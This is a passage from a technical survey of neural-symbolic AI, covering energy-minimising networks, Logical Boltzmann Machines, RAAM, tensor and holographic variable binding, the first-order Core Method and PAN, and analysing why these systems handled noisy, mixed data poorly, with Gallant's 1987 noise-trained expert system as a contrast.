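The lowest-energy state has both units on. But a Hopfield network that starts with both off stays in that local minimum, because switching on either unit alone raises the energy. A Boltzmann machine at temperature 1 can escape. When can-sell is next updated, it switches on with probability 0.27, and if it does, owned then switches on with probability 0.88. In a large network, an escape may require many units to change in the right combination. Simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature gradually, reaches the global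 minimum if the cooling is slow enough, but Pinkas and Dechter point out in *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization* that such a schedule is hard to find. In the worst case, even reaching a local minimum takes a number of steps exponential in the number of units.

Pinkas and Dechter found an exact method for networks without cycles. Each unit calculates the best result its branch can achieve with its parent on and with its parent off, and passes both values towards the root. The root then chooses its state, and the other units choose theirs in order, moving away from the root. This takes time proportional to the size of the network. The method solves the two-rule network above because that network is a chain. It does not work on the network for the rule with the exception, because given, owned and h are all connected to one another and form a cycle.

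For networks with cycles, Pinkas and Dechter proved that no deterministic procedure that is the same for every unit can guarantee reaching the global minimum from every starting state. Their counterexample is a ring of six units whose best states alternate between 0 and 1. Opposite units must end up with different values, but if they start with the same value and update in a certain order, they always receive the same input and take the same value. The proof does not cover random updates. Fixing the values of a few units can cut every cycle so that the exact method works on the rest, but trying every combination of those values takes time exponential in the number of fixed units.

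The difficulty comes from the problem as much as from the network. Deciding whether a propositional formula has any model (satisfiability, or SAT) is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. Penalty logic requires finding the state with the lowest penalty, which is at least as hard. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, who tested a conventional search program on small examples, thought the computation could take too long for practical applications. SHRUTI avoided this difficulty by restricting its rules, whereas Pinkas accepted every formula and gave up the guarantee of a correct answer within a fixed time.

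### Proofs with variables

Pinkas's *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* goes beyond propositional logic with a network that accepts any first-order formulas, including ones with function symbols, and searches for a proof of at most k steps. Its units form a grid in which each row represents one line of the proof. Other units record whether a line comes from the knowledge base, copies another line or follows from the next two. The energy function penalises any line without a valid justification, so if a proof of at most k steps exists, every global minimum encodes one.

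The network binds variables using a pool of general-purpose units. To put Mary in the recipient role of *gives*, it assigns her a unit from the pool and links that unit to the role. If one of these units fails, another can take its place. Small extra penalties bias the network toward shorter or more reliable proofs.

The number of units in that part of the network grows with the cube of k, the maximum proof length, so doubling k multiplies it by eight. The user must also choose k in advance, and failing to find a proof within that limit does not rule out a longer one. Pinkas presented the design without experiments. Every constraint in it adds to the same energy function, with the same risk of local minima.

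### What the networks learned

Pinkas (1991), in *Representation and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, aimed to handle knowledge from "noisy, unreliable sources" and gave a fast procedure for learning an unknown formula from truth assignments that satisfy it. The trained network represents a formula that fits those assignments, and an exact translation turns any symmetric network back into penalty logic. In theory, this is better than C-IL2P's rule extraction, which loses completeness for most trained networks, but the translated formulas may still include unnamed hidden units.

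The main experiments in Pinkas's thesis, *Logical Inference in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, tested search on large, randomly generated SAT problems. Pinkas judged the method superior to existing algorithms if it ran in parallel. Random formulas are a demanding test of search, but they contain no mislabelled patients or missing measurements, so they cannot show whether learned penalties would work on data with such flaws.

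### Logical Boltzmann Machines

Thirty years later, *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) revived the approach with restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a visible layer and a hidden layer, with connections only between the two. All the units in a layer can therefore update at once, and the network can be trained quickly with a method called contrastive divergence. This method passes an example to the hidden layer and back several times, then adjusts each weight according to how far the network has drifted from the example. Pinkas's networks usually have connections that an RBM does not allow, such as the one between the visible units given and owned in the example above.

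Tran and d'Avila Garcez rewrite each formula as a list of alternatives, at most one of which can be true. For example, "owned if given and not lent" becomes "not given", "given and lent", or "given, not lent and owned". Each alternative gets a hidden unit, though a bias is enough for an alternative with a single condition. The energy is −0.5 if one alternative holds and 0 if none does. A rule with k conditions needs only k + 1 alternatives, but other formulas can need exponentially many. For the formula "exactly one of x and y is true if and only if z is true", they show that Pinkas's method also produces an RBM after several conversions. Both RBMs have four hidden units, so in this case the new method is more direct but doesn't produce a smaller network.

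Tran and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2023), tested learning on the seven relational datasets from the CILP++ experiments. They built the initial network from 2.5% or 10% of the data, depending on the dataset, added 50 random hidden units and let training change every weight. The plain RBM had 100 hidden units and no rules.

| Dataset | Aleph | Plain RBM | Logical Boltzmann Machine | Gain over plain RBM |
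|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.9% | 95.6% | 96.3% | +0.7 |
| KRK | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% | +0.1 |
| UW-CSE | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.4% | +0.3 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 78.7% | 79.1% | 78.3% | −0.9 |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 69.5% | 62.9% | 66.8% | +3.9 |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.8% | +3.3 |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 80.5% | 82.7% | 85.0% | +2.2 |

The Logical Boltzmann Machine was the most accurate system on five datasets and beat CILP++ on six. The last column, which is more informative about the logic, shows that the rules helped by two to four points on three of the Alzheimer's datasets and made little difference elsewhere. On UW-CSE, the Logical Boltzmann Machine beat CILP++ by 19 points, but so did the plain RBM. Training can revise the initial weights, which partly answers the question of where penalties come from. However, no experiment corrupted the labels to test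 how the system handles errors.

The 2023 paper also put a Logical Boltzmann Machine on top of image-processing networks, with a rule about which objects are parts of others, as a screen is part of a television. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.645 for recognising parts, against 0.644 for the best of three rival systems. For recognising types of object, it scored 0.828, against 0.816. The gains are tiny, but the experiment used real photographs, which none of Pinkas's did.

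Reasoning remained the weak point. In one test, the formula required 20 variables to be true along with at least one of 10 others. The network found all 1,023 satisfying assignments in 68 seconds, using about 7.5 million samples, or under 1% of the billion possible assignments. Yet this formula is easy, since the 20 fixed values can be read directly from it. With 30 fixed variables, the network needed about four billion samples, even though that was only 0.37% of the trillion possible assignments.

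Random SAT problems were much harder. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, who also rebuilt the Nixon example as an RBM with seven hidden units, report how far each search method got:

- Gradient descent tended to get trapped in local minima above about 20 variables.
- Random sampling, as in a Boltzmann machine, worked below 40 variables and often got stuck on larger formulas.
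- General-purpose stochastic optimisers solved problems with up to 100 variables, or about 200 in the 2023 paper.

If 1,000 steps of sampling brought no improvement, the researchers concluded that the formula probably had no model, though this did not prove it. They then applied the system to MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is penalty logic with equal penalties. *Solving MaxSAT with Matrix Multiplication* (2023) takes a similar approach, building an RBM for each clause and combining them into one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that conventional MaxSAT solvers can handle millions of variables and clauses.

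## Fitting first-order structure into fixed-size vectors

C-IL2P gives each statement its own unit, and SHRUTI runs out of phases after a few levels of nesting, so neither can handle expressions such as mother-of(mother-of(mary)) nested to arbitrary depth. Other systems fix the number of units and encode the structure in the units' values. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many combinations of values, so in principle they can represent infinitely many expressions. RAAM learns such a code from examples, while the first-order version of the Core Method calculates one from a formula. Both depend on small differences between numbers, which are easily lost.

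### RAAM: learning to compress trees

A nested expression is a tree whose leaves are symbols. The tree ((A B)(C D)) has four leaves, joined into two pairs, which are then joined at the top. Pollack (1988), in *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*, trained a network to turn a whole tree into a list of numbers no longer than the list for a single leaf. An encoder takes two lists of k numbers and outputs one list of k numbers, and a decoder does the reverse. Since the encoder's output is as long as each of its inputs, it can serve as an input in the next step. With k = 10, the steps are:

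```
encode:   A, B      →   R1           (20 numbers to 10)
          C, D      →   R2
          R1, R2    →   R3           R3 stands for the whole tree

decode:   R3        →   R1′, R2′     (10 numbers to 20)
          R1′       →   A′, B′
          R2′       →   C′, D′
```

The primes mark approximate copies. After each decoding step, a separate test has to determine whether a result is a leaf or needs decoding again.

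Pollack trained the two parts together as one network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 20 outputs, using backpropagation to make it reproduce its input. The tree above supplies three training examples: the pair A and B, the pair C and D, and the pair R1 and R2. The last example keeps changing because R1 and R2 are the network's own hidden values, which shift whenever the weights do, so Pollack kept the learning rate low. He argued informally that training settles from the bottom of the tree up, because the leaf codes are constant, which lets the codes for the lowest branches settle, and then those above them.

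His first experiment used seven trees of the grammatical structure of short phrases and sentences, built from five parts of speech. Unlike local representations, the trained network's codes were similar for phrases of the same type, even though the data did not label the types. For example, the third of the ten numbers in each code distinguished full sentences from everything else.

The codes can also support inference without decoding. Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a larger RAAM that used codes of 16 numbers for statements such as (LOVED MARY JOHN), including nested ones about what Pat thought John knew. A second network learned the rule "if x loved y, then y loved x" by turning the code for the first statement into the code for the second. Four individuals give 16 possible statements, and after training on 12 of them, the network was correct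 on the other four. It swapped the two individuals in one pass, without phases or units for roles.

This is a rule with variables, learned by backpropagation and applied to new cases. None of the systems described so far had achieved that. But the test involved one rule and four individuals whose codes the RAAM already had, so it gives little evidence that the rule would work for a fifth individual. Pollack conceded that Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about systematicity still stood. The network trained on seven trees could represent only 32 new ones, and many of its new trees were ungrammatical. Voegtlin and Dominey, in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, later responded to the same objection with a version of RAAM that used linear units.

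### Why deep trees came out wrong

Training checks one decoding step at a time, but recovering a leaf four levels down takes four steps in a row. Pollack stopped training when every value in a leaf was within 0.2 of its target and every value in a branch code was within 0.05. He noted that deeper trees would need tighter limits but had not worked out how much tighter.

A simple calculation gives an idea. The decoder has to pull apart codes that the encoder squeezed together, so it may magnify any error in its input. Suppose each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own:

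| Decoding steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

After five steps, the error exceeds the 0.2 that Pollack allowed for a leaf. The error stays within that limit only if each step adds at most about 0.0065 in a tree five levels deep, or about 0.0002 in one ten levels deep. A decoder that shrank errors would avoid this growth, but it would also shrink the differences between trees.

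The decoder also had trouble telling leaves from branches. Leaf codes consisted of zeros and ones, so the usual test accepted a vector as a leaf if every value was above 0.8 or below 0.2. If one value in a leaf drifts from 0 to 0.21, the decoder tries to split a symbol that has no parts, and it may go on splitting the results forever. If all the values in a branch code happen to be extreme, the decoder makes the opposite mistake and stops too early. If each of ten values were extreme 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 11% of branches would pass as leaves. A stricter test would catch some of these branches but reject more real leaves.

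In *Infinite RAAM*, Levy, Melnik and Pollack (2000) blamed this test for RAAM's failure to scale to realistically large structures. *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding*, a project description from Brandeis University, mentions two alternatives researchers had tried. One compares each result with a list of known leaves, and the other trains a separate network to recognise them. Neither prevents errors from growing on the way down to the leaf.

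Blair's *Two Layer Digital RAAM* reduces the errors by allowing only the values +1 and −1 in a code. Rounding to the nearer value after every step removes small errors before they can grow. The paper also adds a hidden layer to both the encoder and the decoder, and assigns the codes before training instead of letting the network develop them. The first row below is Pollack's original set of trees, and the other three rows come from a linguistics textbook and a collection of parsed English text.

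| Trees | Average depth | Subtrees to store | Values per code | Most training passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.1 | 15 | 9 | 250 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 45 | 12 | 1,100 |
| 48 | 5.7 | 169 | 16 | 11,000 |
| 37 | 8.4 | 307 | 17 | 42,800 |

The network stored all 307 subtrees using a computer with 4,096 processors, but a table in an ordinary program could have stored them with much less effort. The trained networks Blair examined also could not store and retrieve any tree outside the training set. Assigning codes in advance had made the memory reliable, but Blair thought it had probably also removed the similarities that let Pollack's network represent a few new trees.

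Levy and colleagues kept continuous values and changed the definition of a leaf. Their decoder has a left and a right transformation, each of which maps a point in a square to another. Applying them repeatedly draws every point towards a fixed fractal pattern called the attractor. They defined a leaf as any point on the attractor, at the resolution the computer uses, so decoding always stops. They also calculated the encoder as the inverse of the decoder instead of training it.

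Levy and colleagues proved that some setting of the weights generates exactly the strings with n copies of a followed by n copies of b, for ever larger n as the resolution increases. No finite-state machine can do this, because it would have to count without limit. Longer strings again require more precision, because the attractor must be computed at a finer resolution. The language has only two symbols, and Levy and colleagues also found weights for it by hill-climbing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.

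### Binding by multiplication

Other researchers avoided learning the code at all. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, bound an individual to a role by multiplying every number in the individual's vector by every number in the role's vector, and stored several bindings by adding the results. For example, let mary = (1, 2), book = (3, 1), recipient = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1):

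```
mary with recipient       book with object        sum
      1   1                    3   −3            4   −2
      2   2                    1   −1            3    1
```

To find the recipient, the network multiplies each row of the sum by (½, ½) and adds the products, which gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary. Using (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for the book. Recovery is exact and needs no clean-up step if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles. With fewer units, the individuals in other roles leak into the answer, and the leakage is stronger when the role vectors are more alike. For random role vectors of 100 numbers, Smolensky's cautious estimate implies that the leakage is as strong as the correct signal at about 13 bindings. Nesting is the greater problem, because the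 vectors grow with every level. If individuals have 100 numbers and roles have 10, one binding takes 1,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role takes 10,000.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size fixed by adding those products together in groups. This operation, circular convolution, combines two vectors c and x of n numbers into a third vector t of n numbers:

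```
t_j = sum over k of c_k · x_(j−k)      (positions wrap around, so −1 means n − 1)

n = 3:    t_0 = c_0·x_0 + c_1·x_2 + c_2·x_1
```

"Mary received the book" becomes recipient combined with mary, plus object combined with book, and the sum can be used in a larger statement without increasing in size. A similar operation with the role recovers the individual, but only as a noisy copy, because n numbers cannot preserve all the products. The clean-up step compares this copy with every vector in a separate memory and returns the closest match. Plate estimated that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. The clean-up memory must contain every item the system might produce, so it grows with the vocabulary even though the vectors do not. Cleaning up intermediate results in a nested structure makes decoding more accurate, but those intermediate structures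 need entries too. Plate's method also requires vectors that look like random numbers. He accepted that sensor data rarely does, and suggested a second memory to translate between the two.

Both methods can represent "Mary" in the role of recipient. Plate's needs no training, whereas he described RAAM's learning as slow and its generalisation as highly variable. But neither method includes the rules for deriving new statements from stored ones, so a designer or a learning procedure still has to supply them.

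### The Core Method: a number for a set of atoms

The first-order Core Method starts from the rules. Its propositional version has one unit per atom and computes T_P, which is impossible when function symbols make the number of ground atoms infinite. Bader and colleagues instead put the whole set of true atoms into a number. Their main example defines even and odd numbers, with s(x) standing for the number after x:

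```
even(0)
even(s(x))   if   odd(x)
odd(x)       if   not even(x)
```

Every ground atom A first receives its own positive whole number |A|, called its level. Here even(0) has level 1, odd(0) level 2, even(1) level 3, odd(1) level 4, and so on. The code for a set I of true atoms is then

```
code(I) = sum of b^(−|A|) over all atoms A in I
```

With b = 4, the set {even(0), odd(1)} has the code 4⁻¹ + 4⁻⁴ ≈ 0.2539. The program's correct answer contains infinitely many atoms, at levels 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on. Its code is about 0.2549, or 0.10011001… in base 4, where each digit shows whether one atom is true.

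The base b has to be greater than 2. With b = 2, the set containing only the first atom would have the same code as the set containing all the later atoms, because ½ = ¼ + ⅛ + …. With b = 4, the atoms after any given one add up to only a third of its value, which leaves gaps between the codes.

T_P now becomes a function from one number to another. A network can approximate it if the program is acyclic, meaning that every conclusion has a higher level than all its conditions. Whether an atom at level n belongs in the output then depends only on which atoms below level n are in the input. If two input sets agree on the first ten atoms, their outputs agree on at least the first eleven. Nearby inputs therefore produce nearby outputs, so the function is continuous. In 1989, Ken-ichi Funahashi and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate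 such functions as closely as desired.

With b = 4, each application of T_P at least halves the distance between any two codes, so repeated applications bring every starting point closer to the same fixed point. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr published this argument in 1999, but it did not include a method for building the network.

In a language with infinitely many individuals, the condition excludes even simple rules such as "owns(y, z) if gives(x, y, z)". Whether Mary owns the book may depend on infinitely many atoms gives(x, mary, book), one for each possible giver x. Each of these atoms would need its own level below that of owns(mary, book), but only finitely many levels are available there. The mother-in-law rule that SHRUTI could not handle is excluded for the same reason. With finitely many individuals and no function symbols, such rules are allowed, but then the propositional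 method already works.

### What the encoding costs

A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision. In base 4 each atom uses two of them, so one number holds about 26 atoms, enough to cover the numbers 0 to 12 in the even-and-odd program. The 45 ground atoms about John, Mary and the book would not fit.

Errors reduce the Core Method's capacity much further, because its code stores every atom in the same number and the safety margin shrinks by a factor of four with each successive atom. The first four atoms are worth 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and 0.0039, so an error of 0.01 can obscure everything beyond about the third. An error of that size rarely matters in C-IL2P, where each atom has its own unit and safety margin.

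Bader and colleagues considered a single number too imprecise for real use, so they spread the atoms over several. Putting the even-numbered atoms in one number and the odd-numbered atoms in another doubles how many fit. A thousand atoms would need about 39 numbers, which is manageable.

The hidden layer is harder to keep small. Sets that agree on the first few atoms have codes in the same small region, a square if there are two numbers. The basic construction puts one hidden unit at the centre of each region and gives it output weights equal to the code that T_P should produce there. For any input, only the unit responsible for that region switches on. Small input errors then do no harm, as long as the input stays in the right region. But there is a region, and therefore a hidden unit, for every subset of the atoms considered:

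| Atoms considered | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 26 | 67,108,864 |

Grounding the same program for the numbers 0 to 12 gives 26 rules, so the propositional Core Method would need 26 hidden units. The first-order construction is larger because it stores T_P as a table of answers and does not use the fact that each answer depends on at most one atom. It can approximate an infinite program to any accuracy, but the grounded network is far smaller at any given accuracy.

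### Training the first-order network

Training can avoid most of this table by adding units only where they are needed. In the procedure Bader and colleagues designed, the unit responsible for each example moves towards the centre of the smallest region that contains both it and the input, and the unit's output weights move towards the desired output. When a unit's accumulated error passes a threshold, the procedure adds another unit in the part of the region where most of the error arose. It also deletes units that contribute too little.

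All the reported experiments use the even-and-odd program. The researchers started the network with a wrong program and trained it on random examples generated by the T_P of the correct one. They tried two settings for deleting units, chosen by intuition and some trial runs. The lenient setting reduced the error but let the network grow, while the strict one removed many units but let the error rise. The system clearly outperformed Supervised Growing Neural Gas, a general-purpose method that also adds units as it learns.

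To test reasoning, they trained a network from scratch, starting with one hidden unit, until its outputs were within a small tolerance of the correct values. They then connected the outputs back to the inputs and started the network from five random points, not necessarily valid codes. In every case it settled close to the code of the correct answer within six steps. This was a success for learning, because the network was trained only on single applications of T_P and could repeat them to reach the right conclusion.

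It is also very little reasoning. Bader and colleagues note that T_P itself takes six steps to settle the atoms that matter at this accuracy. For this program, each step settles one more level, so six steps are guaranteed to settle only the even and odd atoms for 0, 1 and 2.

In the last experiment, which tested the effect of damage, the researchers removed a third of the hidden units at random after 5,000 training examples and continued training. The error rose slightly and soon fell again, and the number of units returned to its earlier level. The network stayed below 80 hidden units throughout, so training did avoid the enormous table. Losing a third of the rules in an ordinary logic program would usually be much more serious, although the network had a steady supply of correct examples to rebuild from.

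Bader and colleagues also write that "noise is generally handled gracefully", because later training can undo wrong adjustments. They report no experiment with noisy data, and all their examples came from the correct program. The network's recovery from missing units is weak evidence that it handles noise, since noisy data would keep supplying wrong examples during training. An example with a wrong output adds to a unit's error total just as a genuine exception does, so steady noise might make the network keep adding units. Bader and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the kind and amount of noise, and that methods for finding them "remain to be investigated".

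The encoding also makes some errors much more harmful than others. If the example wrongly includes the first atom, the target moves by 0.25, but a mistake about the fifth moves it by only 0.001. Giving small numbers more weight is reasonable when the facts are about even and odd numbers. But for facts about customers or patients, someone would have to rank every possible fact, and the network would learn the lowest-ranked ones least accurately.

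Bader and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and left larger and real-world tests for future work. They also had no way to extract first-order rules from the trained network. They suggested translating many candidate programs into networks and choosing the program whose weights were closest to those of the trained network.

### Whole numbers for nested terms

A few years later, Guillame-Bert, Broda and Garcez (2010), in *First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, used whole numbers instead of fractions. Their system, PAN, gives every term its own number by repeatedly combining two numbers into one:

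```
E(m, n) = (m + n)(m + n + 1)/2 + n
```

The formula is reversible, so the network can recover a term's parts with ordinary arithmetic. If a, b and f are numbered 1, 2 and 4, the term f(a, b) becomes 775. One more level of nesting, f(a, f(a, b)), gives about 10²¹, which is too large for a standard 64-bit integer.

Guillame-Bert and colleagues also saw that a network might treat such codes as quantities. If a, b and c are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the network could produce c by adding a and b, even though the sum is meaningless. They therefore gave each whole number its own dimension in a very large vector and stored only the dimensions in use. In effect, every term has its own unit again, as in a local representation. Fixed modules, which backpropagation cannot change, take terms apart, compare them and build new ones. The network learns only which combination of tests should lead to a conclusion.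 Guillame-Bert and colleagues tried PAN on a chess problem and a standard puzzle about classifying trains, both of which supply their data as ready-made logical atoms.

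## Why these systems did not extend to noisy and mixed data

Like most of these systems, PAN received its data as ready-made logical atoms. The table below compares the main systems on this point and four others. CILP++ has its own row because it accepted relational data and França tested it with wrong labels.

| System | Who supplies the symbols? | Does it learn? | Does it handle variables? | Tests with errors | Largest test |
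|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | An expert | Yes | No | Damaged rules, unaltered data | 3,190 DNA sequences |
| C-IL2P | An expert | Yes | No | Simulated faults, one alarm missing | 1,000 DNA sequences |
| CILP++ | A program, from facts that people had encoded | Yes | Only within its input columns | Up to 30% of labels reversed | 1,236 examples |
| SHRUTI | The designer | A little, in later versions | Yes, without function symbols | None | Half a million random rules and facts |
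| Pinkas's networks | The designer | Yes, from assignments that satisfy a formula | Only in an untested design | None | Large random logic problems |
| RAAM | The designer, for the leaves of each tree | Yes | One rule, four individuals | None | 307 subtrees, in Blair's version |
| First-order Core Method | The designer | Yes | Yes, for acyclic programs | Hidden units removed, correct data | One program with three rules |

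The figures in the last column measure different things, since SHRUTI's rules were randomly generated and KBANN's sequences came from real genes. The column on errors has the fewest entries. Only CILP++ was tested with wrong labels, and it performed poorly. Several explanations for this record are plausible, but they don't all apply to the same rows.

### Symbols that people had to supply

Suppose Mary's hospital record contains a chest X-ray, a blood potassium level of 5.4, a blank field for smoking and a doctor's note that reads "No fever. Mother had pneumonia last year." Someone would have to turn all four entries into values for named units before any of these systems could reason about Mary.

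The potassium level is the easiest. Towell and Shavlik's encoding for numbers, with one input unit per interval, gives:

```
d = distance from the middle of the interval, divided by its width
z = 1/(1 + e^d)
activation = z² / (sum of z² over all intervals)

interval       d       z      activation
3 to 4        1.9    0.13        0.05
4 to 5        0.9    0.29        0.26
5 to 6        0.1    0.48        0.69
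```

If the smoking field in Mary's record is blank, KBANN can set it to 0.5. An ordinary logic program treats what it cannot prove as false, so the rule "low-risk if not smoker" would fire even though nobody had asked Mary whether she smokes. In the same way, a rule that lets a school bus cross the railway line if no train is coming would let it cross when nobody had looked for a train.

The note is harder to encode because it records that Mary has no fever and that her mother had pneumonia. A program that searched it for medical words would switch on the units for fever and pneumonia, and both would be wrong for Mary. SHRUTI could keep the two women apart once it had the correct statements, but its designers had to convert sentences into bindings before entering them.

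The X-ray is the hardest input to handle. A greyscale image of 512 × 512 pixels has 262,144 values, about a thousand times the number of inputs in KBANN's splice-junction network, and no expert can write a useful rule about a single pixel. A radiologist or another program would have to supply KBANN with an atom such as "shadow on left lung". In principle, an engineer could have connected an image network to that input and trained the two together, since sigmoid units pass corrections backwards. But saturated units would block most of the correction. A KBANN unit at s = −6 passes back about 0.01 of it (a slope of 0.0025 times a weight of 4), and two such units in a row pass back about 0.0001.

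*Knowledge as Invariance* (Sagel, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mismatch from the network's side. Neural networks take fixed-length vectors, but tables, graphs, sets and logical expressions don't come in that form. Mary's list of medicines may have two entries or ten, and their order is irrelevant. A vector has to put them in some order, so ten medicines can be written in 3,628,800 ways, and an ordinary network would have to learn that all of them mean the same thing. Converting between continuous and discrete data also loses information, and without continuity, gradient-based training is almost impossible.

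This explanation fits every row of the table except, in part, RAAM, which learned codes for trees but not for the symbols at their leaves. But other learning programs of the period also depended on people to choose the features, so the explanation doesn't set these systems apart from their competitors. Towell and Shavlik illustrate how much that choice matters with a computer and a cookie, which look alike under one set of features and unlike under another.

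### One unit for every possible fact

Take a database with 100 two-place relations, such as "employs" or "is a parent of", over 10,000 people. The number of ground atoms is

```
100 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000,000
```

A network with one unit per atom needs ten billion units before it contains any rules. A single rule with three variables, such as "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z", adds a trillion instances, each with its own hidden unit. Almost all of the atom units would stay off. If the database holds 100 true facts per person, only a million atoms, or 0.01% of the total, are true. An ordinary database program stores only those atoms.

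This problem affects KBANN, C-IL2P and Pinkas's propositional networks, but it played no part in the DNA tests, where the inputs were a fixed list of letters. SHRUTI, RAAM and the first-order Core Method avoid it and pay in other ways. In 2004, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, listed several of these costs:

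- Some networks match nested terms directly, with local units. If the terms double in size, these networks need about four times as many units and eight times as many connections.
- In extensive tests, RAAM and its variants could not reliably store and recall terms more than five levels deep. Blair's digital version went deeper, but only for trees in its training set.
- Nobody can tell in advance how many copies of a rule a query will need, and even without function symbols the number may be exponential. SHRUTI fixes a maximum. A related system called BUR makes no copies, and as a result it can draw false conclusions from relations with more than one place.

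Network size therefore helps to explain why the systems with the best learning results kept to fixed lists of properties. It has little to do with the problem of noise, because even a network of three units can lack a way to represent a fact as uncertain.

### How errors multiply

Exact logical inference carries every error in the facts it uses into its conclusions. If a conclusion depends on ten independent facts and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

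| Facts needed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are right | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

Adding rules to catch missed cases also adds false conclusions. If ten rules can each establish the same conclusion, and each has an independent 5% chance of firing by mistake, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors are correlated, as when a clerk types the wrong name throughout a file, all ten facts are right more than 60% of the time, but when one is wrong, several others probably are too.

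The promoter rules, which accepted no promoters before training, are an example of this effect. If each letter of TATAAT matches at most 85% of the time, independently of the others, all six match in at most 38% of promoters, and the rules required other matches as well. The M-of-N rules extracted after training tolerate some mismatches, but they also produce more false positives. In the example with ten facts, at least eight are right 99% of the time. If each condition holds half the time by chance in cases outside the class, a rule that requires all ten accepts 0.1% of these cases, and an "eight of ten" rule accepts 5.5%.

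Several systems started from hard inference and softened it, KBANN through training, SHRUTI through graded beliefs and Pinkas's through penalties. Noise tolerance was also one of the main reasons for using neural networks. In a call for papers for a workshop on logical inference with neural networks, De Gregorio (1999) complained that most reasoning systems could neither tolerate noise nor learn. Yet few designers measured how much noise their own networks could tolerate.

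### A noise model from 1987

Gallant (1987) had done so before any of the systems in the table existed. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* extended MACIE, an expert system whose knowledge base is a neural network trained on examples. The test problem was an invented factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. MACIE had to choose among nine diagnoses (eight faults and normal operation) from eight yes-or-no readings. Each reading had its own error rate, from 5% for the taste test to 25% for one of the two hydrogen gauges. Only about one set of readings in four was free of errors.

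Gallant kept the knowledge about faults separate from the knowledge about noise. A table lists the readings that each fault would produce if every instrument worked. The training program then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a diagnosis at random, with a weight that reflects how often it occurs and how important it is to detect.
2. Take its correct readings and reverse each one with the error rate of that instrument, leaving the diagnosis unchanged.
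3. Present the result to the network as a training example.

Ten thousand repetitions took about a minute. Gallant then scored each method on groups of 1,000 noisy examples.

| Method | Correct diagnoses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Network trained with noise | About 810 |
| Network trained without noise | About 750 |
| Always choosing the most frequent diagnosis | 513 |
| Choosing at random | 111 |

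The network trained without noise was right on every error-free example, while the network trained with noise was right on only 90% of them. Training with noise reduced accuracy on perfect readings but improved it more on realistic ones.

An explicit noise model also makes it possible to check the network's decisions. Gallant reports that the network diagnoses a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges look normal but all the other readings fit such a fault. By the paper's own figures, a broken fuel cell is a better answer. It produces the same pattern on the other six readings, so only the two gauges and the weights matter:

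```
hydrogen fault:     20 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.75     (both gauges are wrong)
fuel-cell fault:     2 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 1.28     (both gauges are right)
```

When errors are independent, a weighted sum of the readings can represent the best diagnosis exactly, so the training procedure probably caused this mistake.

MACIE could also work with missing readings by calculating whether they might change the outcome. In a small example, one diagnosis has a total of 4 and another has −3. The two unknown readings can narrow this gap of 7 by at most 2, so MACIE rules out the weaker diagnosis without either reading. It then prompts the user for just one reading to decide between the two remaining diagnoses.

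Gallant's method needs known error rates and treats errors as independent. It has no variables, and Gallant recommended it for classification and diagnosis, not for tasks that involve search. But KBANN and C-IL2P were also classifiers, and their designers could have altered training examples as Gallant did. The 1990s systems therefore lacked noise models even though a technique was available.

### Systems that reasoned and systems that learned

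Bader and Hitzler observed in 2005 that most neural-symbolic systems could learn or reason, but rarely both. They connected this with the type of network used. What they call standard networks pass only real numbers between simple, similar units, with little feedback, and backpropagation works well on them. Special-purpose units make structured knowledge easier to represent, but the usual training methods don't apply to networks that use them.

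The table broadly supports this. SHRUTI handled the most rules but learned the least. KBANN learned well from real data but had no variables. C-IL2P combined logical inference with learning, but only for propositional programs, and training removes the guarantee that its inference is exact. The first-order Core Method also combined the two, but only for one tiny program.

Bader and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2004, that training might erase the initial knowledge when the knowledge ought to guide the training. Towell and Shavlik had experimented with a way to prevent this. They added a penalty to the training error for every weight w that moved away from its initial value w₀:

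```
penalty = λ · sum over all weights of (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)
```

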